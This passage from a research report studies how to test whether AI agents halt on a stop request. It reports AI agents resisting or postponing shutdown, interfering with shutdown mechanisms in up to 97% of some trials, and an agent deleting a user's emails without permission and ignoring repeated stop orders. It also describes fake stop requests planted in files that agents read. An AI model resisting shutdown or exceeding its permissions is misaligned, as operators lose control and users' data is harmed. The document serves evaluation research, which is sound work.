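The migration agent in the earlier examples could receive a stop request before any command, but a language-model agent receives one only when the program running the model passes it on. A shutdown test may therefore measure what the model writes in response to the request, how the program handles the request, or both.

### Tokens, messages, tool calls and tasks

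A language model writes one token at a time. The tokens form a message, which may contain reasoning, an answer for the user, and tool calls, which are requests for the program that calls the model to take an action, such as running a command or editing a file. OpenAI's *Running agents*, a guide for software developers, describes how the program calls the model, reads the output, carries out any tool calls and calls the model again. When the model produces a final answer with no more tool calls, the program returns the result.

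If each command of the database migration takes one tool call, the agent performs one task with twelve tool calls and perhaps several thousand tokens. The program can count all of these but not the options, because nothing in the loop marks where one option (copying the table) ends and the next (switching the application over) begins. A judge has to find that boundary from another source, such as a plan the agent wrote in advance.

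The loop also limits when a model can respond to a stop request. A model can't read a new message while writing one unless the program interrupts it and inserts the text. Usually, the model's first chance to obey comes when the program next calls it, which may be after a two-hour command has finished.

### What the model writes and what the program does

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) emphasises that a model's output becomes an action only when a program carries it out. For example, a model asked to send an email produces a request, and the program that holds the email account sends the email. A model's written refusal to shut down has no effect unless the program acts on it. An operator can also stop the program by ordinary means, such as revoking a password or cutting a connection, whatever the model writes.

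A model can also agree to stop while its earlier commands keep running. Perez lists six places where someone could halt an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the chips, and the power supply. Stopping the model leaves the instructions it has already issued in effect, and halting the agent at any of the six places cannot recall a message already sent.

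Tests of agent software have found this problem in practice. In tests reported in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), researchers pressed Ctrl-C, the usual keyboard shortcut for stopping a program, during a 30-second command. The harness (the program around the model) immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but the command ran to the end and took effect in all three trials. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) reports similar faults in widely used kinds of agent software, where a tool call can take effect after the program has reported a cancellation or a timeout. A judge who reads only the messages would conclude that such an agent stopped at once, but the tool calls show that it didn't, even though the model did nothing wrong.

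Developers choose how often the program running an agent checks for a stop request. According to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, checking once per step adds little overhead but may let another tool call start, while checking before every tool call and model request prevents this. Agno, a system for building agents, lets the current step finish before it cancels a run, to avoid leaving things half done. In CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start*, the program waits for a safe point, but a developer can set a time limit, such as five seconds, after which the program cancels the agent and any sub-agents immediately. The operator then knows the longest possible wait, however long the agent's steps are.

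In February 2026, an agent called OpenClaw deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta. Yue had told it to suggest deletions but not to act without permission. In the exchange that Willison (2026) published, Yue told the agent to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m. while it went on issuing commands. According to OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), Yue finally had to intervene physically. Yue explained that the inbox was so large that the agent's record had to be condensed, and the original instruction was lost. This explains why the deletions began, but not why they continued after Yue told the agent to stop. We can't tell from a log of messages and commands whether the model read the requests and carried on, or the program held them back.

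### Interrupting a model while it reasons

Some tests interrupt a model before it has finished a message. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) gave models mathematics and programming problems and interrupted them after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the reasoning each model had needed without interruption. They used models with published weights because most companies' interfaces don't let outsiders interrupt a model's reasoning.

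In a hard interruption, the program closed the reasoning section and made the model answer. On difficult problems, early interruptions led to answers up to ten times their normal length, because the models kept reasoning inside the answer. In programming tasks, they often did this in code comments. The reasoning therefore stopped at once if we judge by sections of the message, but continued if we judge by tokens.

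Wu and colleagues also asked models to answer faster without forcing them to stop. The models generally wrote less, but on hard problems they sometimes stopped reasoning almost immediately, and accuracy fell by up to 30%. When the interruption corrected the problem itself, accuracy fell by up to 60% if the correction came late. Some models treated the correction as suspect and continued with the original problem. Wu and colleagues removed this difficulty on the easier mathematics problems by adding a sentence, written as if by the model, stating that the user had sent the correction.

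None of these interruptions was a request to shut down, since the model still had to produce an answer. The program running the model can shut it down in the middle of a message by stopping token generation, whether or not the model cooperates. The model's cooperation matters at the next message, when the model can choose to halt or issue another command.

### 63,000 stop requests

Biyani and colleagues examine this choice in a test called ShutdownMod. They took 50 tasks or sessions each from SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software projects), Terminal-Bench 2 (difficult command-line jobs) and SWE-chat (recorded sessions between developers and coding agents). They cut each recording at ten points, inserted one of six stop requests and asked seven models to respond, for a total of 63,000 trials.

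The shutdown requests were a plain order to stop, an emergency halt from a human overseer, a production incident, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task and a warning that the token budget was almost used up. Each carried a digital signature that the model could ask the program to check before deciding. The program blocked all task commands, so the scores depend on what the models tried to do next.

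Overall, models postponed or refused the request, or tried to continue the task, in 0.8% of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The table gives these non-compliance rates by model, along with rates from a smaller set of trials in which models could not check the request.

| Model | SWE-bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, with check | SWE-chat, with check | SWE-bench, no check | Terminal-Bench, no check |
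|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 11.0% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 6.7% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 23.0% |

In the main trials, a reply that neither stopped nor attempted any work, such as an empty one, counted as no decision rather than non-compliance. A model can therefore have a low rate of non-compliance without almost always stopping. On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 has a non-compliance rate of 0% but registered a stop in only 93.9% of trials, and DeepSeek registered a stop in 71.5%.

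This also affects the comparison between trials with and without the check. In trials without it, Biyani and colleagues counted a reply as non-compliant if it didn't register a stop, postponement or refusal. Removing the check raises the published overall non-compliance rate from 0.8% to 6.6% on SWE-bench and from 3.6% to 17.3% on Terminal-Bench. If we instead count every failure to register a stop in both sets of trials, the rates rise from 3.2% to 6.6% and from 9.7% to 17.3%, respectively. By this report's calculation, failures roughly double without the check, a much smaller increase than in the published rates.

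Agents sometimes failed to comply even when they could check a request. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of non-compliant responses came after the program had confirmed the signature, compared with 25.1% on SWE-bench and 11.4% on Terminal-Bench. Readiness to stop can also be a weakness when there is no check. The researchers hid fake stop requests in files and query results that agents read while working. Gemini stopped for 26 of 32, Grok for 15 and Qwen for none. An agent that halts whenever it reads a stop request in a file is easy to sabotage, and it isn't obeying an authorised person.

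Compliance also depended on how the order to stop was worded. On SWE-bench, the budget warning produced the most non-compliance. Kimi treated one such warning as a deadline for finishing, writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

The models may have behaved differently because they recognised that they were being tested. Two other language models estimated the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. Their estimates averaged 0.95 for SWE-bench, 0.97 for Terminal-Bench and 0.79 for SWE-chat. The SWE-chat figure is close to the 0.81 they gave a separate set of real transcripts, so the SWE-chat results are probably the best guide to ordinary use, at least for software work.

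### Does it matter when the request arrives?

Non-compliance did not consistently increase as agents neared the end of a task, though we might expect it to if they wanted to finish what they had started. On SWE-bench, it rose unevenly from 0.3% in the first tenth of the recordings to 1.2% in the last. On Terminal-Bench, it peaked at 4.5% just after the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end. On SWE-chat, it stayed between 1.2% and 1.5%.

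The Terminal-Bench average combines models that changed in different ways:

| Terminal-Bench | First tenth | 50–60% of the way | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 4.0% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 21.6% | 11.5% | 2.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.0% | 10.7% | 8.7% |

Qwen's rate fell mainly because it became less likely to dismiss the request as suspicious. This has little to do with how much work was left.

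Position is the share of the agent's messages that came before the request, or on Terminal-Bench the share of the outputs it had received, so it doesn't measure time or work done. An agent might spend forty messages reading files and then fix a fault in two, in which case it would have changed nothing by the 95% position. On the two benchmarks, each model continued from its own recording, so the same position could fall at different stages of the work for different models.

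The reasons agents gave are more direct evidence, although they may not be the real reasons. Another model sorted the non-compliant responses by reason. Agents said their work was nearly finished in 14.4% of these responses on SWE-bench, 5.4% on Terminal-Bench and 8.0% on SWE-chat. Kimi, for example, confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine and then postponed it because its fix was complete but not yet submitted.

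On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose by 0.88 percentage points between the first and last tenths of the recording. Claims to be nearly finished contributed only 0.24 points, while responses with no stated reason contributed 0.72. On Terminal-Bench, agents most often claimed to be nearly finished just after the middle of the recording and hardly ever did so at the end.

### Interfering with the shutdown mechanism

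In ShutdownMod, a request always arrives. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending one would get a perfect score. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish tested whether models would prevent shutdown in *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026). They gave models a task in an environment with a shutdown mechanism and recorded whether the models interfered with the mechanism to finish the task.

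Perez summarises more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly instructed to allow it. Most were more likely to interfere when that instruction was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that normally take priority over the user's messages.

The experiment shows that several models would interfere with a shutdown mechanism to finish an ordinary task, but its rates don't estimate how often agents resist shutdown in normal use. Perez notes that experiments of this kind use artificial dilemmas, that models often suspect a test, and that nobody has measured how common the behaviour is in real deployments. The models in this experiment were also older than those in ShutdownMod.

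### What if agents may finish what they are doing?

An operator might reasonably let an agent finish its current unit of work before halting. The agents' scores in these tests would then depend on what counts as a unit. The following analysis is this report's own.

Almost all the non-compliance in ShutdownMod would still count if agents were allowed to finish their current message or tool call. The shutdown request reaches the model between messages, so any task command in its reply is a new one. A small exception arises on Terminal-Bench, where a reply that only asked the terminal to wait could count as non-compliant, even though the agent may have been letting an earlier command finish.

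Letting an agent finish its current option could excuse more commands, since a new command might complete a subtask rather than start another. The scoring doesn't distinguish these cases, and it doesn't exempt commands that would leave things in a safe state. If the migration agent received a shutdown request while the shop was offline and tried to bring it back online before halting, the SWE-bench rules would count this as non-compliance.

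The percentages above correspond to 24 claims of being nearly finished on SWE-bench, 40 on Terminal-Bench and 22 on SWE-chat. Excusing all 86 would lower the overall non-compliance rates only slightly, from 0.8% to 0.7% on SWE-bench, from 3.6% to 3.4% on Terminal-Bench and from 1.4% to 1.3% on SWE-chat. But about half of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench gave no reason, and some of those agents may also have been completing a subtask.

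Agents that explicitly put the task before a request to stop are harder to excuse. Such responses make up 25.8% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, 22.0% on Terminal-Bench and 12.0% on SWE-bench. These agents would pass only if the operator let them finish the whole task, and a stop request would then have very little effect.

In another group of responses, the agent accepted the order to stop but chose "defer", the command for postponing, without asking for more time or mentioning unfinished work. This group makes up 51 of the 275 non-compliant responses on SWE-chat to which the researchers could assign a reason, including 42 of the 91 that came after the plain order to stop. These agents may have misunderstood the command, or they may have gone on working if the test had continued. Permission to finish a unit doesn't help to classify them, because they didn't claim to be finishing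 anything. If all 51 would have halted, the non-compliance rate on SWE-chat would fall from 1.4% to 1.1%.

An agent that interferes with a shutdown mechanism is not corrigible, whichever unit of action we choose. Permission to finish an option allows the agent to respond late, but not to stop people from making or enforcing the shutdown request.

To find out whether agents really finish the current unit, researchers would have to let them keep running in a safe test environment after the shutdown request. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) has a suitable basic design. It sends a halt after the agent's first or second command in a longer task and counts how many more commands the agent runs. However, it uses two old models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

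Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, use a similar count for changed instructions. They interrupt agents working on websites, usually 60% of the way through, and measure the share that complete the revised task within k further actions. When users added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in about 50% of cases within ten actions and 55% within thirty. For stop requests, the corresponding measure would be the share of agents that halt within k commands. ShutdownMod measures something close to this for k = 0.

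The request should also arrive at different points within an option, and the agent should write down its plan beforehand so that nobody can redraw the boundaries afterwards. In the database migration, the options end after commands 5, 8 and 12. Three kinds of agent would then run the following numbers of extra commands:

| Last command before the request | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
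| Agent that finishes the current option | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent that finishes the whole task | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent that always runs one more command | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the shutdown request comes after command 6, all three agents issue command 7, so a test that scores only the next reply can't distinguish them. From command 9 onwards, an agent that finishes the option behaves the same as one that finishes the whole task, so requests near the end of a run can't distinguish those two. A request is most informative just after an option ends, when an agent that was only finishing its current unit has no reason to continue. A search found no published test that times its requests this way.

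## At which level should an agent be judged?

Every test of shutdown or reward hacking relies on some unit of behaviour, such as a message, a command or a run. An evaluator has to choose that unit unless there is a single correct way to count an agent's actions, and philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether there is one even for people.

### One act or several?

In 1957 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who moves his arm up and down, and by doing so operates a pump, refills a house's water supply and poisons the people inside. Anscombe counted this as one action, not four (quoted in Pfeifer, *Actions and Other Events*, 1989). In these circumstances, moving his arm is operating the pump, and it is also poisoning the household.

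Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, takes the same view of someone who flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. The person performs one act, which can be described in four ways. The descriptions still matter, because a reason may explain the act under one description but not another. Wanting to turn on the light explains why the person flipped the switch, but not why they alerted the prowler.

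Alvin Goldman argued that these are different acts. In an example from his *Action and Crime*, Ned's piano playing puts Dolly to sleep and wakes Molly, who is in another room. If playing the piano and putting Dolly to sleep were the same act, they would have the same effects. But playing the piano woke Molly, and putting Dolly to sleep does not seem to have woken her. Acts can also differ in their causes. A man who is tense after a quarrel answers the phone with a very loud "hello". His tension explains why he said it loudly, but he would have said "hello" anyway.

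Defenders of the single act reply that such sentences may sound odd and still be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* compares them to "a man married his widow", which is true of any man whose wife outlives him. Goldman answers that these defenders must explain the oddity without assuming there is only one act. Another objection is that Goldman's view implies that even lazy people are very busy. Goldman responds that being busy depends on effort, not on the number of acts.

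An evaluator can judge an agent without deciding whether Davidson or Goldman counts acts correctly. Suppose the migration agent deletes the old table before the 5 p.m. review, which frees disk space and makes it impossible to go back to that table. Davidson would count one act and Goldman three. On either view, the evaluator has to find out whether the agent meant to prevent going back or only to free space.

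The dispute does affect totals, however. Pfeifer quotes the philosopher Monroe Beardsley on a woman who shot her boyfriend. She received ten years for manslaughter, seven for possessing a deadly weapon and seven for possessing it with intent to injure. Beardsley asked how the two possession charges could be distinct crimes, each deserving its own punishment, if they were not distinct actions. Similarly, a command that breaks one rule against deletion and another against obstructing reviews could count as one violation or two. Evaluators must specify whether they are counting commands or broken rules.

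These philosophers divided up descriptions of the same stretch of behaviour, while steps and options divide behaviour by time. Michael Thompson's argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also presents, is about time. Someone who intentionally pushes a stone across a yard also intentionally pushes it halfway, and a quarter of the way, and so on. If Thompson is right, there is no smallest action, so even the finest description of an agent in steps is one choice among many.

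Ordinary judgment is not a neutral guide either. In experiments by the philosopher Ulatowski, people distinguished actions differently depending on whether the outcomes were morally good or bad. Evaluators who choose the unit of action after seeing the results could do the same without noticing, so they should choose it beforehand.

### Permission for the part and for the whole

Moral philosophers face a closely related problem. Lars Bergström and Hector-Neri Castañeda pointed out in the 1960s that an act and a more specific version of it may have different consequences. *Maximalism vs. Omnism about Permissibility* (Portmore 2016) illustrates this with a doctor, Doc, whose patient Pat needs an injection.

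| What Doc does | Result |
|---|---|
| Injects the proper dose | Pat recovers, and all is well |
| Does not inject the drug | Pat suffers for a few days, and Doc loses her licence |
| Injects the wrong dose | Pat dies, and Doc goes to prison |

Doc is forming the intention to kill Pat, so if she injected the drug, she would give the wrong dose. If we judge each act by its consequences, Doc ought to inject the proper dose, because that would have the best result, but she ought not to inject the drug, because that would kill Pat. She can't follow both verdicts, because she can't inject the proper dose without injecting the drug.

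Portmore's solution is to apply the test only to maximal acts, roughly the most specific courses of action open to the agent. A less specific act is permissible if some permissible maximal act includes it. Injecting the drug is therefore permissible, because it is part of injecting the proper dose. This view is called maximalism. Its rival, omnism, applies the same test to every act. Portmore argues that omnism can avoid the contradiction only by giving a strange explanation of why the best course is permissible, namely that a best course includes it. Brown also defends maximalism in *Maximalism and the structure of acts* (2017), by examining how acts imply one another.

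In *Binary act consequentialism*, Gustafsson (2024) prefers to compare each act only with not doing it. This brings back the conflicting verdicts about Doc. Gustafsson accepts such conflicts because the agent can escape them. If Doc gave the proper dose, it would no longer be true that injecting the drug would kill Pat, so she would have done nothing wrong.

A judge of compliance should work from the whole course of action to its parts, as maximalism does. The migration agent may delete the old table as part of a course in which the review comes first, but it doesn't follow that it may do so as part of one that prevents a reversal. Portmore rejects the opposite procedure, which starts with the least specific acts, because it would permit any act that includes a permissible one. Under that procedure, a parent would be permitted to feed a child glass because feeding a child is permissible.

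Other parts of the theory don't carry over. Portmore holds that if an act is permissible, so is everything the agent must do to perform it. But an owner's permission to copy a table doesn't cover deleting backups to make room for it. An instruction also doesn't usually require the best possible course of action. A judge of compliance should therefore use the units of the instruction. For "move the table", the unit is the finished job, and for "keep the shop online until 6 p.m.", it is every moment until then. If the owner has dictated commands, it is each command.

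Another difficulty is that an agent that begins a course of action may not finish it. In an example by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. It would be best to accept and write the review, but if the professor accepted, the review would never get written, which is worse than declining. Portmore's answer depends on how much control the professor has now. If a firm resolution now would ensure that the review gets written, the professor should accept. If no present resolution would make a difference, accepting and writing is not currently an option, so the professor should decline.

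An agent that takes the shop offline may be in a similar position. If it might switch to another option before bringing the shop back, it shouldn't get credit in advance for a brief, harmless outage. The evaluator needs to know whether anything at the start of the option ensures that the agent will complete its last step.

### Results or sequences of choices?

The level of description also affects judgments about what an agent wants. Thornley imagines an agent that pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. After three trades at $1 each, it has its original flavour and $3 less. If it cares only about flavours, it has wasted its money, and we might expect a more capable agent to change its behaviour. But if it cares about sequences of trades, it may have got what it wanted.

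Thornley argues that theories about how rational agents behave predict nothing until someone specifies what the agents' preferences are about. One can always redescribe what an agent's preferences are about so that the agent looks consistent. Thornley accepts this but notes that the more complicated preferences may be harder to train.

Evaluators also have to say in advance whether final states or sequences matter. If they decide afterwards, they could excuse almost any agent by supposing that it wanted the sequence it produced.

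### Is this only a problem of vocabulary?

A sceptic could say that observers who disagree about whether an agent passed are disagreeing only about words, like people who argue about whether a tomato is a fruit. On this view, a full record of the agent's steps settles every fact, and options are just a convenient way to summarise that record.

This is partly right. When the migration agent runs two more commands after a stop request and then halts, both observers know what happened. If the owner says two more commands are acceptable, the observers have nothing left to argue about. Clearer instructions would settle many disputes about compliance.

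However, corrigibility also concerns what an agent is trying to do and what it would have done in other circumstances. Thornley's condition is that the agent does not *try* to prevent or cause the pressing of the button. A record of one run may not show whether an agent meets this condition. Thorstad describes a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when asked, although it would rather eat it. A film of a walk on which nobody gave the dog a command would not show whether it obeys, even if the film captured every movement.

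Judging an agent's reasons raises the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Mary, who eats asparagus that is both delicious and healthy. If she would have eaten it even if it tasted bad, but not if it was unhealthy, then she ate it for her health. Her movements at the table are the same whether she eats for health or for taste. Likewise, an observer can tell the evasive migration agent from the alphabetical one only on days without a review.

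The sceptic's best reply is to ask for a larger record, listing every step the agent would take in every possible situation. Such a record would settle the questions about counterfactual conduct, and anyone who also knew where the options began and ended could use it to work out the choices at other levels. But no evaluator has such a record. Even ten circumstances that may each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations for a single task, so the evaluator has to decide which to vary. Thinking in terms of options helps the evaluator choose to vary the time of the review rather than, say, the name of a file. Identifying the agent's aims may also require evidence from inside the agent, since Davidson argues that the reason for an action is also its cause.

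Logs from shutdown tests run under one instruction can miss how differently a model behaves under another. Thorstad reviews an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which models could interfere with a shutdown script. Without an instruction to allow shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When the user's message told them to comply, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. An instruction that gave shutdown priority over everything else reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%.

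A team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how they should shut themselves down. Telling the models why they were being shut down had the same effect, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace them. Thorstad concludes that the original results are weak evidence of resistance when both the request and its reasons are clear. That seems fair, but an operator in an emergency may have no time to give reasons, so the results under the brief instructions still matter. Even a complete log from one of these conditions would not have shown what happened in the others.

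### Five candidate levels

The comparison that follows, including its examples, is this report's own.

The right place to look for a refusal is the agent's own decision points. An agent has refused if it reads a stop request, could halt and chooses another command. If it can't reconsider until its option ends, it hasn't refused, although its design may be unacceptable. People also benefit from not reopening some decisions. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that plans for the future settle questions, so someone who has decided on a holiday in Daytona Beach can book a hotel instead of deliberating again. But an agent that sticks to its plan without reconsidering should still let its operator stop it. Judging the agent only at its decision points ignores the delay between a stop request and the end of the option. It also rewards developers for making options longer, which may require only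 a change to a training setting.

Counting the points where the environment responds is more useful for studying how an agent adapts. If the migration agent deletes damaged rows only after learning that the row counts don't match, the environment's response helps explain the hack. Counting this way misses harm that needs no feedback. An agent could run all twelve commands in one script, so that the environment responds only once. That would count as one step, and a judge who looked only between steps would find the old table already gone.

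For shutdownability, the points where a person can intervene matter most. However the agent organises its choices, the owner wants to know how long a stop request takes to work and what can happen in the meantime. Evaluators should measure this delay in seconds as well as commands. There may also be nobody ready to press the stop button. If an agent schedules a deletion for 3 a.m., when the owner is asleep, an evaluator could still count every second of the night as an opportunity to intervene. The test should therefore include the people who would be on duty and the information they would have. It must also check whether the agent avoids situations in which people can stop it.

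Farquhar and colleagues' advice to use the largest unit the overseer can evaluate accurately suits an overseer who approves work in advance. However, overseers may overestimate their own ability, and an agent can make a long plan look simpler than it is. A designer could measure how well overseers evaluate plans by planting known faults in plans of different lengths. If reviewers catch 95% of the faults in ten-command plans, 90% in fifty-command plans and 40% in two-hundred-command plans, an owner who requires 90% should choose fifty-command plans. A single dangerous command would still need its own check.

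Requiring an agent to pass at every level is sensible for a few absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on disabling the off-switch, but as a general standard it can make passing impossible. Suppose a stop request arrives while the shop is offline. A rule for steps forbids any command except halting, and a rule for options forbids leaving the shop offline. The agent must break one of these rules unless the designer has given one priority or approved a fallback.

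Adding levels also produces more false alarms. If checks at three levels each wrongly flag 5% of honest runs, and their errors are independent, then 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of honest runs will fail at least one check. An evaluator who wanted a particular verdict could keep adding levels until any agent failed, or could help an agent pass by counting only violations that appear at every level. If Thompson is right that actions have no smallest parts, an instruction to check "every level" is incomplete, and the evaluator has to list the levels in advance.

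### What an evaluation should report

Readers who disagree with an evaluator's choice of level should be able to apply their own. The following method is also this report's own proposal. It starts with a log of when each event happened and which option was in progress. In this invented example, the model issued commands 6 to 8 together in one message.

| Time | Event | Option in progress |
|---|---|---|
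| 14:00:00 | Program starts command 6, which takes the shop offline | Switch the application over |
| 14:00:05 | Owner sends a stop request | Switch the application over |
| 14:00:06 | Program starts command 7 | Switch the application over |
| 14:00:10 | Program starts command 8 | Switch the application over |
| 14:00:15 | Command 8 ends, and the program passes the request to the model | None |
| 14:00:16 | Model halts | None |

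These six lines show that two commands but no new options started after the request, and that the delay was 11 seconds. The system therefore fails a rule against further commands and a ten-second deadline, but passes a rule against further options and a fifteen-second deadline. The log also shows that the model halted as soon as it received the request, so the fault lies in the program. A reader could not have worked out any of this from a published result of "fail" alone.

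The log is useful only if the report explains how the evaluator drew the boundaries between options. The boundaries might come from a plan the agent wrote beforehand, from the designer, or from training, in which case the report should give the termination rule and the settings. The evaluator should fix the boundaries, the exact wording of the rule and any permitted fallback before looking at the results. Empty or unclear replies need their own category so readers can decide whether to count them as failures.

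A report that gives violation rates should also list the number of violations, commands and options in each run, so that readers can see how the violations cluster. It should also mark commands that broke more than one rule, since readers may want to count either commands or broken rules. If the full logs contain private data, the evaluator can replace names and file contents with codes and keep the times, order and types of events.

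Judgments about aims need matched runs as well. The report should include the exact instructions and any differences between conditions, such as whether the agent expected a review. Suppose the migration agent deletes the old table before writing its summary on 18 of 20 review days but on only 3 of 20 other days. Publishing both figures shows that the order depends on the review, which the combined figure of 21 out of 40 days would hide.
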